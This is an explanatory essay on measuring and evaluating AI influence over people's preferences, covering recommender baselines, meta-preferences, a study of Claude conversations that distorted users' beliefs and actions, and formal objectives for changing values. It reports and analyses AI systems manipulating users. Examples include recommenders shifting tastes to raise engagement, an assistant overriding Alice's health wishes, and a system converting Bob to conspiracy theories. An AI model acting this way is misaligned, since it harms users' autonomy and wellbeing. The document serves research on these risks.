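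### Random recommendations

In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues describe an ideal baseline in which a user can see and take in all the available content, not just the small, biased selection that a recommender offers. No such user exists, so they approximate this baseline with a random recommender and call the changes that happen under it "natural preference shifts".

When a recommender picks items at random, what people see still affects them. In a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, users become more interested in whatever topics they are shown, so their preferences drift even when the recommendations are completely random.

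The outcome also depends on the catalogue. If nine-tenths of a site's videos are clips, a random feed will be nine-tenths clips. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) offers a partial solution. Its baseline is the content that a user has agreed to see, sampled at random by default. A viewer who follows only documentary makers would get only documentaries. But if she follows people because the site recommended them, the baseline already reflects some of the site's influence.

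### Trusted policies and rules of drift

Farquhar and colleagues consider the most principled baseline to be a default policy that people trust. For the video site, this might be a public broadcaster's schedule. The analyst works out how a viewer's tastes would have developed if that policy had chosen her videos. This requires a good simulation of the viewer and some agreement about whom to trust.

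An analyst who can't simulate a policy can instead use a rule for how people's tastes normally drift, but it is easy to choose the wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues tried a rule that slightly strengthens each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) starts from hedonic adaptation, the psychological idea that people return to a resting opinion some time after a temporary change, and infers that people who consume less recommended content should drift back to their original preferences. If someone who used to prefer documentaries has just come to love clips, the first rule predicts that she will love clips more next year, while the second predicts that she will go back to documentaries if she uses the site less.

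The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues is an imperfect test of the second rule. People's views did not move back when the researchers switched the algorithm off, but those people still followed the accounts they had found through it, so they may have kept seeing almost as much of what had influenced them.

### Safe shifts and the 2022 simulation

The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues built a measure from two of these baselines, no change in taste at all and the changes that happen under random recommendations. The researchers treated these as candidate "safe shifts", meaning changes they trusted not to be especially harmful, and measured how far a recommender took people from them. They did not try to define good changes in taste.

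The measure uses the paper's model of engagement, in which a person with tastes *u* gets the value *u*·*x* from an item *x*. If *x*ₜ is the item she chooses at step *t*, *u*ₜ is her tastes at that time, and *u*ₜ^safe is what her tastes would have been under a safe shift, then the distance is

D = Σₜ E[*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ^safe]

The distance is how much more she gets from the items she chose than she would have got from them with her safe tastes. It is large if a recommender has given her tastes that suit its content and that she would not otherwise have had.

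The researchers tested this on simulated users. At each step, users adjusted their tastes partly towards whatever they expected to find more engaging. The researchers also made users more predictable in two regions of taste, which gave recommenders an incentive to move them there. They scored each recommender on the sum of three measures of engagement, judged by users' current, initial and natural tastes. The penalised recommender was trained on all three measures, while the others were trained only on the first.

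| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender scored 35% lower than the short-horizon one (1 − 6.33 ÷ 9.69), which scored 40% lower than the penalised one (1 − 9.69 ÷ 16.05). Judged only by users' current tastes, the long-horizon recommender scored highest and the penalised one lowest. A company that looked only at engagement would have chosen the long-horizon recommender, although its recommendations would have been worth nothing to users by their original tastes.

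Subtracting the third column from the first gives the distance from natural tastes, which is 8.58 for the long-horizon recommender, 3.70 for the short-horizon one and 0.71 for the penalised one. These distances seem more informative than the percentages, because the sum mixes influence with engagement. The researchers also trained the penalised recommender on the same three numbers they used to score it, so its high score shows that a recommender can learn to stay close to these baselines with some loss of engagement, but not that users were better off.

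A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from a record of what users saw and chose. They used this model both to train recommenders and to evaluate them. Measured against users' true tastes, the long-horizon recommender trained with this model scored 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The model estimated these scores as 7.17 and 15.15, so it ranked the two versions correctly but gave the unpenalised one more than twice its true score.

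### A worked example

The effect of the baseline is easiest to see with a single item. Suppose the first number in each pair stands for documentaries and the second for clips. The site shows the viewer a clip, (0, 1), and after two years her tastes are (0.2, 0.8). The value she gets from the clip is

0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

When she joined, her tastes were (0.6, 0.4). Without the site they would have shifted to (0.5, 0.5), perhaps because of the baby, and with a rival site to (0.3, 0.7).

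| Baseline | Tastes | Value of the clip | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she joined | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Natural change | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A rival site | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Her tastes moved by 0.4, of which 0.1 would have happened anyway, and the site moved her only 0.1 further than its rival would have. If a regulator investigates any distance above 0.2, the site fails against the first two baselines and passes against the third. All three distances are correct, but they measure different things. The comparison with the rival is a poor defence if both sites do the same thing to people. A cigarette company could use the same comparison to show that its brand is hardly more harmful than another.

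The distance can also be negative. If her tastes would have shifted even further towards clips without the site, to (0.1, 0.9), the distance from natural change would be −0.1. The site would have slowed her drift towards clips, which is still influence by the formal definition, but an analyst who looked only for large positive distances would miss it.

### Chronological feeds

Most experiments on real feeds compare what people see, do or believe under different feeds. The usual baseline is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. These experiments do not use the 2022 formula, which requires an estimate of each person's tastes over time.

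Twitter showed posts in reverse chronological order until 2016, when it began to rank them by predicted relevance. It kept nearly two million daily active accounts on the chronological feed as a control group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used this group to show that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. The finding is about what appeared in people's feeds and doesn't show whether their beliefs changed.

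A chronological feed is also biased, because it shows the most posts from whoever posts most often. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) compared the chronological and algorithmic feeds on Twitter (now X). News made up 3.26% of the tweets in the chronological feed and 0.94% in the algorithmic one. The chronological feed's news sources were also more extreme and closer to the user's own politics, though not significantly more or less reliable. Treating the chronological feed as neutral would therefore mean counting the algorithm's less extreme selection of news as a distortion.

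Switching an algorithm off does not recreate a world without it. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes this criticism of the earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, in which people on the chronological feed still saw posts that others had received from the algorithm and shared. Gauthier and colleagues found a similar problem within individual accounts, where the algorithm had changed the baseline by changing whom people followed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had been moved to the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout.

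The two feeds can also affect each other when people use both. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) had automated accounts browse both feeds on X, and warns that an account's engagement in one feed may change what the platform shows it in the other.

Even a temporary change can have lasting effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a platform's short campaign for the public good. The recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. Comparing the months before and after would have mixed the campaign's effects with the recommender's.

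Another possible baseline is not using the platform at all. Gauthier and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less politically polarised, whereas moving people to a chronological feed in 2020 had no detectable effect on polarisation. The years and methods differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a study that compares two feeds will miss any effect the feeds have in common.

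### One person or everyone

Most of these experiments change only some people's feeds. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once. They fitted a model to Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022, with separate parts for what people see and how they respond, and then replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed.

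In the simulation, people retweeted slightly less but spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets. The audiences of those accounts also became less segregated in every month the researchers studied. An experiment on individuals could not have detected this, because segregation is a property of the whole network. The model does not show whether anyone's opinions changed, and it matched the real monthly figures less closely for segregation (a correlation of 0.61) than for engagement (0.86). It does show that "without the algorithm" can refer to two different baselines, one in which a single person is without it and one in which everyone is.

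### Older versions, rivals and forecasts

Companies often compare a recommender with an earlier version of itself. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a field experiment at Netflix in which a control group kept the old recommender while other users received a series of improvements. This comparison measures the effect of the improvements well, but it cannot detect any influence that the old and new versions share.

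Another study of Netflix shows how much the choice matters. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, built a model of what two million American users chose to watch, and checked it against a randomised experiment. They estimated how far engagement would fall if Netflix replaced its recommender:

| Replacement | Fall in engagement |
|---|---|
| Random recommendations | 16% |
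| The most popular titles for everyone | 12% |
| The kind of method Netflix used ten years earlier | 4% |

The same recommender has an effect four times as large when compared with random recommendations as when compared with its predecessor. These figures measure how much people watch, not whether their tastes changed.

The study also separates what people already wanted to watch from what the recommender added. A user who sees a title recommended is much more likely to watch it than an average user who does not. About 51% of that gap exists because the recommender picks people who were inclined to watch the title anyway. Another 42% comes from choosing people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect, and only 7% from the effect a recommendation would have on anybody. Attributing the whole gap to the recommender's influence would therefore overstate how much it changed what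 people watched.

The idea of a trusted alternative has also been tried on real feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) recruited 9,386 social media users in 2024 and tested five new ways of ranking their feeds, four of which aimed to reduce polarisation. Surveys measured outcomes including political attitudes, empathy and mental health. This allows a much more direct comparison than a simulation does. But anyone who uses a depolarising feed as the baseline has already decided that less polarisation is better.

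When there is no control group, researchers can forecast a baseline from past trends. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) does this for changes to Facebook's algorithm, and measures the effect as the difference between the forecast and what happened. It reports a large and lasting effect on the share of political posts in people's feeds, while the number of political posts barely changed. The choice of what to measure can therefore matter as much as the choice of baseline. Such a forecast assumes that the old algorithm would have continued, so it cannot show what people would have seen with no algorithm.

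### When natural change is bad

The most serious objection to natural baselines is that the way people would have changed without the system may itself be bad (Carroll et al., 2023).

Suppose a young man's friends are gradually drawing him into a group that hates immigrants, and he would join without an AI system's influence. He asks a chatbot about crime, it gives him accurate figures, and he doesn't join. By the natural baseline, the chatbot has influenced him a great deal. If he instead uses a video feed that pushes him towards the group just as quickly as his friends would have, the feed's measured influence is zero.

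One reply is that an imperfect baseline can still help people decide what to investigate. The 2022 paper proposes safe shifts for this purpose. If a recommender's effects differ greatly from them, someone should look into it further. The paper acknowledges that its list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless policies.

This reply works for the chatbot, because a reviewer who read the conversation would see that the young man had asked a question and received an honest answer. It doesn't help with the feed, which nobody would review. It also fails when a baseline is part of a training objective, because the penalty then applies without anyone checking whether the influence was good.

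Using several baselines would catch more cases but also raise more false alarms. The feed has no measured influence on the young man when he is compared with his natural course, but comparing him with his starting point would show a large change. The same comparison would also wrongly flag a boy who had discovered chemistry. Reviewers should see each distance separately. In the worked example, the average of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 is about 0.27, and a reviewer who saw only that figure would not know that the rival site changes people almost as much.

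A harder objection to answer is that any baseline is a political choice. Someone who chooses a chronological feed as the baseline chooses a particular mix of news sources, and someone who chooses natural change accepts whatever influence families, friends and newspapers would have had. But people who disagree about politics can still agree on what a comparison measured. A Republican and a Democrat can both accept that moving people from X's chronological feed to its algorithm changed their priorities, even if they disagree about whether the change was an improvement.

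## Preferences about one's own preferences

A baseline can show how much a system has changed someone's preferences, but not whether she welcomes the change. Someone who asks a recommender to get her interested in mathematics may change as much as the documentary viewer did, but she wanted to change. Philosophers call a preference about one's own preferences a second-order preference or meta-preference. If a system could learn which preferences people want to have, its designers might be able to tell welcome influence from manipulation without deciding for everyone what they should want.

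### Frankfurt's addicts

The idea comes largely from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be the one you act on. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example "I want to want to concentrate on my work."

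Frankfurt's best-known examples are drug addicts. An unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and she wants the desire to abstain to win. A wanton addict has the same conflict but doesn't care which desire wins. A willing addict is happy to act on the craving. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict's will is not free because it is not the will she wants to have. The wanton's will is not free either, because there is no will she wants to have.

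All these addicts take the drug, so an observer who saw only their behaviour could not tell them apart. A video site has the same problem if it measures only watch time. Suppose three people each watch fifty clips a night, for the same total time. One wishes she preferred reading, one has never thought about it, and one considers the clips the best part of her day. The second person also poses a problem for any method that relies on meta-preferences, since she may have none for the site to learn.

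### Kinds of meta-preference

Ashton and Franklin (2022) apply this idea to recommender systems in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They sort a person's likes and dislikes into four kinds, according to how the person feels about having them.

| | Likes something | Dislikes something |
|---|---|---|
| Likes this about herself | Righteous pleasure: she enjoys long documentaries and is glad she does | Righteous hatred: she can't stand cigarettes and is glad of it |
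| Dislikes this about herself | Guilty pleasure: she enjoys a film and wishes she didn't | Guilty hatred: she dislikes exercise and thinks the worse of herself for it |

These labels describe how someone feels about a preference she has now. She may also want, or not want, to have some preference in future. Ashton and Franklin call this a conative preference. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. The two attitudes often go together, but a man who is slightly ashamed of loving reality television might still be sorry to lose the pleasure. A person may also want to be different only for some purpose. Ashton and Franklin mention the psychologist Brian Little's example of an introverted professor who acts like an extravert to teach well.

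People also care about how their preferences change. The mushroom hater might happily acquire the taste through good cooking but object if someone used hypnosis to instill it. Franklin and colleagues call these preference-change preferences. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that unconscious methods of changing people interfere with their autonomy because people then cannot correctly understand why they have their preferences. This is one reason to care whether influence is covert, even if manipulation can sometimes be open.

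A system can respect one of these attitudes while ignoring another. For example, a chatbot might cure the man's fear of lifts by making him dependent on the chatbot.

### The argument for learning meta-preferences

Ashton and Franklin's argument runs as follows:

1. Recommenders change what people prefer, and people welcome some of these changes.
2. Causal analysis can show that a recommender caused a change, but not whether the change was welcome.
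3. Only the person's meta-preferences can settle that.
4. Therefore any solution to preference manipulation has to take them into account.

They also criticise two methods from the research on baselines, which are penalising departures from natural change and preventing a system from using changes in people as a means to reward. They call the reasoning behind the penalty promising but consider random recommendations a poor stand-in for natural change. They also point out that a system can fail people by leaving them as they are. If the mushroom hater wants to lose that dislike, a cautious recommender that never suggests a mushroom dish traps its user in an unwanted preference, even though its measured influence is zero.

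People welcome some changes to their preferences, but calling a change welcome doesn't specify whether they welcomed it beforehand or only afterward. The documentary viewer did not want to lose interest in documentaries when she joined the site, but now that she has, she doesn't mind.

The claim about causal analysis also seems right. Suppose a music service moves two subscribers towards jazz with the same playlists, and only one of them had wished to appreciate jazz. A diagram of causes would look the same for both. Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly observe that, in their formal model of influence, changing the story behind an example without changing the mathematics can make the same influence look desirable or sinister. Designers would still need causal analysis, because they can't respect a preference about how one changes without knowing what caused the change.

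The claim that only meta-preferences can settle the matter is too strong. If a chatbot invents statistics to make someone buy insurance, most people would call that manipulation without asking how she feels about wanting insurance. Ashton and Franklin could reply that this judgement still relies on a meta-preference, because nearly everyone objects to having their preferences changed by a lie. That is plausible, but a designer who can assume that people dislike being lied to does not have to learn it for each user. Learning meta-preferences matters most where people differ, as they do about jazz, religion, ambition and evening phone use.

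### Meta-preferences that a system has shaped

Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could aim to change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their approval. Suppose a site's reward counts only the viewing time that results from changes its users approve of. The site could increase its reward by offering changes users already want, but it would also have an incentive to influence what they approve of, perhaps by showing them a stream of clips about how everyone deserves to switch off in the evening.

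Ashton and Franklin say it is unknown how easily this could happen. Citing the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, they describe meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. But two years of scrolling a feed, or several months of daily conversation with a chatbot, may change a wish that a new restaurant would not.

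Philosophers have raised the same problem about Frankfurt's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), accounts of this type count an addict as governing herself if she has no objection to her addiction, and treat the origin of her higher-order attitudes as irrelevant. Critics reply that someone whose education left her unable to question her own attitudes would be under the control of whoever indoctrinated her, even if she sincerely endorsed the result. Frankfurt hints at the same worry when he writes that a person may also feel a lack of freedom on realising that the match between her will and her wishes is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". If the documentary viewer's tastes and wishes match today, the site did much to produce that match.

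One answer is to count a meta-preference only if the person can examine it and give it up when she sees reason to. This helps with indoctrination, but someone then has to judge whether she is really reasoning, and she can be wrong about that herself. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy, ethical* lists outside manipulation and social conditioning among the things that can interfere with this kind of reasoning. Appealing to preferences about meta-preferences does not help, because a system could influence those as well.

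Another answer is to ask what she would want with full information, plenty of time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues object that choosing these conditions already relies on a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than in calm reflection. For them, what they would want after a week of careful thought might be the wrong standard.

### Adapted wishes and unimaginable changes

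Meta-preferences can be misleading even when no AI system has influenced them. People sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this pattern in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Suppose a woman has looked after her sick father for years and has had no time for friends. At first she wished she still enjoyed going out. Now she says that she is a homebody and likes being one. A companion chatbot that accepted this without question would help her stay in, even after her father had recovered.

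A system would be wrong to ignore every adapted wish, though. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has adapted to a misfortune, and nobody should try to restore his old longing to run. The woman's case seems different because her circumstances may improve, and because she might want something else if she had a free evening and somebody to spend it with. A good system could suggest such an evening and see what she says, which is itself a modest form of influence.

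Some changes are too unfamiliar for people to have reliable wishes about them in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that certain experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about. A woman who has never had a child cannot consult her preferences about becoming a mother as she can about buying a car. Months of intimate conversation with an AI companion might be similar for some users.

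Paul suggests that people can still choose whether to discover what such a life is like. Similarly, someone who cannot say whether she would welcome a change may have firm views about how it should happen. For example, she might accept slow, reversible changes and refuse secret ones.

*Constructive Alignment* treats "bounded influence" as a meta-preference for limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences over a period, and how quickly. It turns this into a rule by measuring the distance between successive versions of the person's preferences and capping both each step and the total. The standard can vary, so an educational program might be compared with a human tutor.

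A monthly cap and a total cap are both needed. In the worked example from the discussion of baselines, the site itself moved the viewer's taste for clips by 0.3 over two years, or 0.0125 a month if the movement was steady. A cap of 0.02 a month would have allowed this, but a total cap of 0.2 would have stopped it after sixteen months. The total cap might also stop a recommender from finishing what the would-be mathematician asked for.

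### Alice and her assistant

In the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, a woman called Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget all that and order fast food.

She may have made the second request only because she is hungry, while still wishing that she did not want a burger. In that case, her original instruction was meant for this situation. But she may also have decided on reflection that she was too strict with herself. The assistant could ask which it is, though a hungry person has a reason to give whichever answer gets her the burger. It could also offer to change the rule starting tomorrow. If she has really changed her mind, she loses little by waiting.

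In the paper's harder version of the case, the developers of Alice's assistant trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her original wishes and supports her eating unhealthy food. She ends up truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have found this outcome horrifying.

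Asking Alice what she wants to want doesn't settle this, because her answer depends on when she is asked. It is more useful to ask how she wanted to change. If the assistant falsely told her that her test results were fine, her present contentment rests on a false belief, and she might withdraw her approval on learning the truth. But if she hears exactly what the assistant did and why, sees her test results, and still prefers her new life, then the earlier and later Alice disagree, and neither is obviously confused.

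In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that a person making a decision should give weight to the values of her past, present and future selves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusing the burger is worth 10 to the earlier Alice and costs the later one 6. If the earlier Alice gets weight *w* and the later one gets the rest, the assistant should refuse when

10*w* > 6(1 − *w*)

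which means when *w* is above 0.375. The sum is easy, but someone still has to choose *w* and decide whether a unit of value means the same to both. Counting selves has another odd effect in Alice's case. If every year of her life gets equal weight, an assistant that changes her early and permanently will produce decades of later Alices who approve of what it did.

### Meta-preferences that should not win

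Carroll and colleagues (2023) warn that respecting some meta-preferences may be ethically unacceptable. Franklin and colleagues mention people who wish they didn't have racist instincts, and a system could reasonably help them. But a man can also wish he felt more contempt for his neighbours. A teenager with an eating disorder may be proud of disliking food and want to dislike it more. Her dislike counts as a righteous hatred in Ashton and Franklin's table, and a chatbot that strengthened it would be respecting her meta-preference.

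Designers can also give too much weight to less alarming wishes. Someone who loves pop songs may faintly wish she liked opera. A music service that played her only opera would respect this wish but leave her with music she doesn't enjoy. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. Designers who learn people's meta-preferences therefore still have to decide how much each one should count and which ones to refuse.

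### Asking people

The simplest method is to ask in advance. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answers into account. The drawback is commercial, since Meta would lose most of the attention of people who now spend twenty hours a month on Facebook but say they would like to spend five.

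Ashton and Franklin propose that if a recommender could predict how an item would affect a user's preferences, it could ask whether the user was comfortable with that before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which let viewers avoid content they would rather not react to. But a rating covers one film, while the documentary viewer's taste changed over many clips. At fifty a night, she would have seen about 36,500 in two years, each moving her taste by roughly 0.00001, and she would have agreed to every one. A more useful question would describe the effect of the whole series, for instance that people who watch like this often lose interest in longer films within two years. To ask it, the site would have to forecast changes in its users' tastes, which would also make it better equipped to cause them.

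A system can also show people what it has inferred about them. In Ashton and Franklin's example, a recommender infers from someone's viewing that she likes 1970s musicals. If she says this is wrong, the recommender can treat that viewing as an anomaly instead of showing her more musicals.

The way a system asks people about their preferences influences their answers. Users will probably become more adventurous if a recommender asks "Would you like to become more adventurous?" than if it asks "Are you happy with your current taste?" *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that people often work out what they want while a system is asking them, and that its suggestions influence what they decide. The paper recommends that systems present suggestions as provisional and let people express partial or uncertain preferences.

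Finally, Carroll and colleagues suggest that, in addition to asking in advance, a system could ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Asking both times works well when the answers agree, as they would for the man who wanted to lose his fear and is glad he did. If someone wanted a change and now regrets it, the system at least has a reason to help her undo it. The documentary viewer and the later Alice were unwilling before and content afterwards, and asking them again would not resolve that conflict.

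### What people click and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured how far a real feed departs from its users' stated wishes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the first ten from the person's chronological feed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said for each whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

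Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its choices of political tweets less, by 0.18. The political tweets it chose were also much angrier than the chronological ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so at least on politics, time spent and stated preferences conflicted. However, the differences are small and give little support to the idea that users did not want the feed as a whole.

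Milli and colleagues also tried ranking about twenty tweets for each user by what the user said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell greatly and users did not see more from their own side. That improvement came from the researchers adding their own judgement about hostility to what users had asked for.

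The experiment's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The experiment also didn't measure meta-preferences directly, since someone who wants to see more tweets like a given one may still wish she were less interested in them. And because it surveyed people on only one day, it can't show whether the algorithm had already shaped what they said they wanted. That is a serious possibility, because in a later experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, the algorithm changed both people's political priorities and the accounts they followed.

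### Regret in conversations with Claude

For chatbots, the best evidence on regret comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and elsewhere. They used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They define values as deep principles that guide a person across situations, which are close to meta-preferences. Transcripts seldom reveal these principles, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion and looked separately for signs that it had happened.

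Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. The study found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%, or about 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

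People reacted to the two kinds of distortion in opposite ways. In about fifty cases, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In about fifty others, users had come to believe elaborate falsehoods, including conspiracies against them, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them still expressed these beliefs and showed no regret.

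User ratings showed the same split. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements scored well below average. The method partly explains those low scores, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret. The approval of conversations with distorted beliefs is more informative, because the researchers did not select those cases by whether the user was pleased.

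These findings come from one company's product, and the ratings were made mainly by another of that company's models. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Even so, the contrast between the two groups is a reason for caution about relying on approval given afterwards. Someone who sends an insincere message soon sees the reply and can judge what she did, whereas someone who has come to believe that her colleagues are spying on her will judge the chatbot by that belief and may thank it for warning her.

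Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could occasionally check in with users, and that models which remember a user's values might be less likely to distort them. Alice's assistant could then remind her what she had asked for, and why, before ordering the burger. The memory limits in the proposed EU KIDS Act would make this difficult with children.

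## Eight objectives for preferences that change

When the earlier and later Alice disagree about what her assistant should have done, whoever trains the assistant has to decide which Alice's values to score it by. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues model this problem mathematically, with a person whose values a system can change. They test eight plausible objectives for the system on small examples. Each objective either rewards influence that seems wrong or leaves the system unable to do much.

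### A model in which values can change

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a model called a Markov decision process. At each step, the system sees the state of the world, *s*, and takes an action, *a*, which leads to a new state, *s′*. A single reward function scores every step, and that function cannot change.

Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which also appears in their definition of influence. Their version has five parts:

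- *S*, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the cognitive states the person could come to have;
- *A*, the actions open to the system;
- T(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from θ to θ′; and
- R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step.

An action can now change the person as well as the world. Each θ is roughly a version of the person, and any version can score any step, including one that happens while she is a different version. For example, a sober woman can have firm views about what her friends should do with her car keys when she is drunk.

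Over *H* steps, version θ gives a policy π the expected total

EU_θ(π) = E[Σₜ R_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)]

The problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy has the highest total by the values of every version of themselves the person could become. A version counts if at least one policy has some chance of producing it, however bad that policy is.

A single reward function that includes a person's values as one more fact about the world would still have to specify which version of her values counts when an action changes them. The most obvious choice, scoring each step by what she values at that step, is only one of the eight objectives.

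### Bob and the conspiracy theories

An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him keep or return to his natural values. The two versions of Bob score these actions very differently.

| Judged by | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's natural values | 10 | −100 |
| Bob's influenced values | −100 | 100 |

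The natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, whereas the converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he lost his new beliefs. No policy is best by both sets of values, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the designers score each step by the values Bob has when it happens. Over three steps, converting him and then feeding his new interest scores

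−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

while doing nothing scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. A system trained on this score would learn to convert him. Over two steps it would leave him alone, because influence would score 0 and inaction 20. By his natural values, three steps of conspiracy theories score −300.

The result depends on the numbers the researchers chose. A defender of this scoring method could say that if conversion is so bad for Bob, his natural self should give it a much lower score. If the first step scored −1,000, influencing Bob would not yield a higher total until the thirteenth step. Carroll and colleagues reply that if the natural Bob may lower his score to block the conversion, the converted Bob may raise his to secure it, and neither has a reason to stop. They compare this to strategic voting. The scores would then reflect how hard each version was bargaining instead of how much the outcome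 mattered to him.

### Derek and his poems

The trouble with Bob comes from counting his new values. One possible fix is to count only the values he started with, which would seem to leave a system no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues test this idea on an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it will not make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he does become a poet, he will come to hate the life. A system scored by Derek's initial values would push him into poetry and keep him at it, even though he would by then score his life at −10 per step. The system would have changed his values without being rewarded for the change, because becoming a poet would change them.

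Derek's case is less clear than Bob's. He accepted in advance that poetry might make him unhappy, and some people would say that a good assistant should help him try. It is harder to defend an assistant that keeps encouraging him for as long as it runs and gives no weight to anything he later says against his original ambition.

### Scoring by present or later values

The table gives all eight objectives. R(θ, *t*) is the score that version θ of the person gives to step *t*, θₜ is the person's version at that step, and P_noop is a probability under the inaction policy. The last two columns show what a system trained on each objective would do in Bob's case, if he began with his natural values and had at least three steps ahead of him, and in Derek's case, if he began with his ambition.

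| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | E[Σₜ R(θₜ, *t*)] | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | E[Σₜ R(θ_H, *t*)] | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step |
| Initial | E[Σₜ R(θ₀, *t*)] | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Natural shifts | E[Σₜ Σ_θ P_noop(θₜ = θ) R(θ, *t*)] | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Constrained | E[Σₜ R(θₜ, *t*)], using only policies under which the person's path has the same probabilities as under inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
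| Myopic | E[R(θₜ, *t*)], for each step by itself | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Privileged | E[Σₜ R(θ\*, *t*)], for one chosen θ\* | Depends on θ\* | Depends on θ\* |
| ParetoUD | No single total; every version must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

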